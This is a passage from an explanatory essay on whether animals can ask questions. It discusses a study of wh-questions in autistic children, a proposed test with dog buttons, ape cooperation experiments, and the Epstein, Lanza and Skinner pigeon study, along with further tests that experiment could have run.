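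Autistic children who speak fluently also tend to ask fewer questions than other children. *Investigating the Grammatical and Pragmatic Origins of Wh-Questions in Children with Autism* describes a study by Helen Tager-Flusberg of six autistic boys, who asked 9.3 questions with words like "what" and "where" per 1,000 utterances. Other children with similar language skills asked 28.2. The boys' grammar improved at about the same rate as the other children's, so grammar doesn't explain the difference. They may have been less interested in getting information from people, or less aware that people had information they could use. The same two explanations are possible for apes, and counting questions doesn't show which is right.

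Alqunaysi describes another study that suggests a simpler test for animals with trained signals. Two boys learned to say "I want" and "Where?" A child needs "I want" to get a toy on a high shelf and "Where?" to find one that is out of sight. If a dog had a button for each, its owner could put its ball on the shelf on some days and hide it on others. A dog that pressed "where" only when the ball was hidden would be distinguishing a request for the ball from a question about where it is.

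### What animals have done so far

Researchers do not seem to have tested any animal in all four conditions, although several experiments have covered parts of the design. Townrow and Krupenye varied what a bonobo's partner knew, but the bonobo always knew where the food was. The monkeys that touched an icon for hints touched it less as they learned the answers, but they had no partner. In the tests with a knower and a guesser, chimpanzees had to decide whom to trust, but they did not have to signal to anyone. Melis and Rossano found only a handful of cooperative tasks in which one ape lacked information it needed, and in these the researchers mainly studied the signals of the ape that had the information.

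The pigeons Jack and Jill came closer to asking. In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* (1980), Epstein, Lanza and Skinner trained the birds separately for five weeks and then housed them together for five days. By then both responded correctly on more than 90% of trials. When either bird was slow, the other often pecked hard at the partition between them.

To check whether Jack was using Jill's answers, the researchers covered her letter keys for a session of 135 trials. He then chose the right one of three colours only 30% of the time, about what guessing would produce. This is good evidence that he normally used her answers. His first peck also looked like what the paper calls a "spontaneous request for information".

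But the paper also explains the conversation entirely by rewards. Epstein and his co-authors thought a similar account would explain the exchanges between the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin, and comparable human conversations. They may be right about how all of these speakers learned to converse. But their account doesn't address whether Jack's ignorance affected what he did, and the experiment couldn't show whether it did, because the colour was hidden from him on every trial.

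The researchers could have found out with a few more tests. On some trials, they could have let Jack see the colour and rewarded him for going straight to the matching key. On others, they could have put a shutter in front of the curtain that hid the colour, so that Jack could see that Jill had no way to look. If he had skipped "What color?" on both kinds of trial, he would have shown the pattern in the last column of the table. The researchers would then have had to change how Jill found out the colour and see what Jack did on the first trial after the change.
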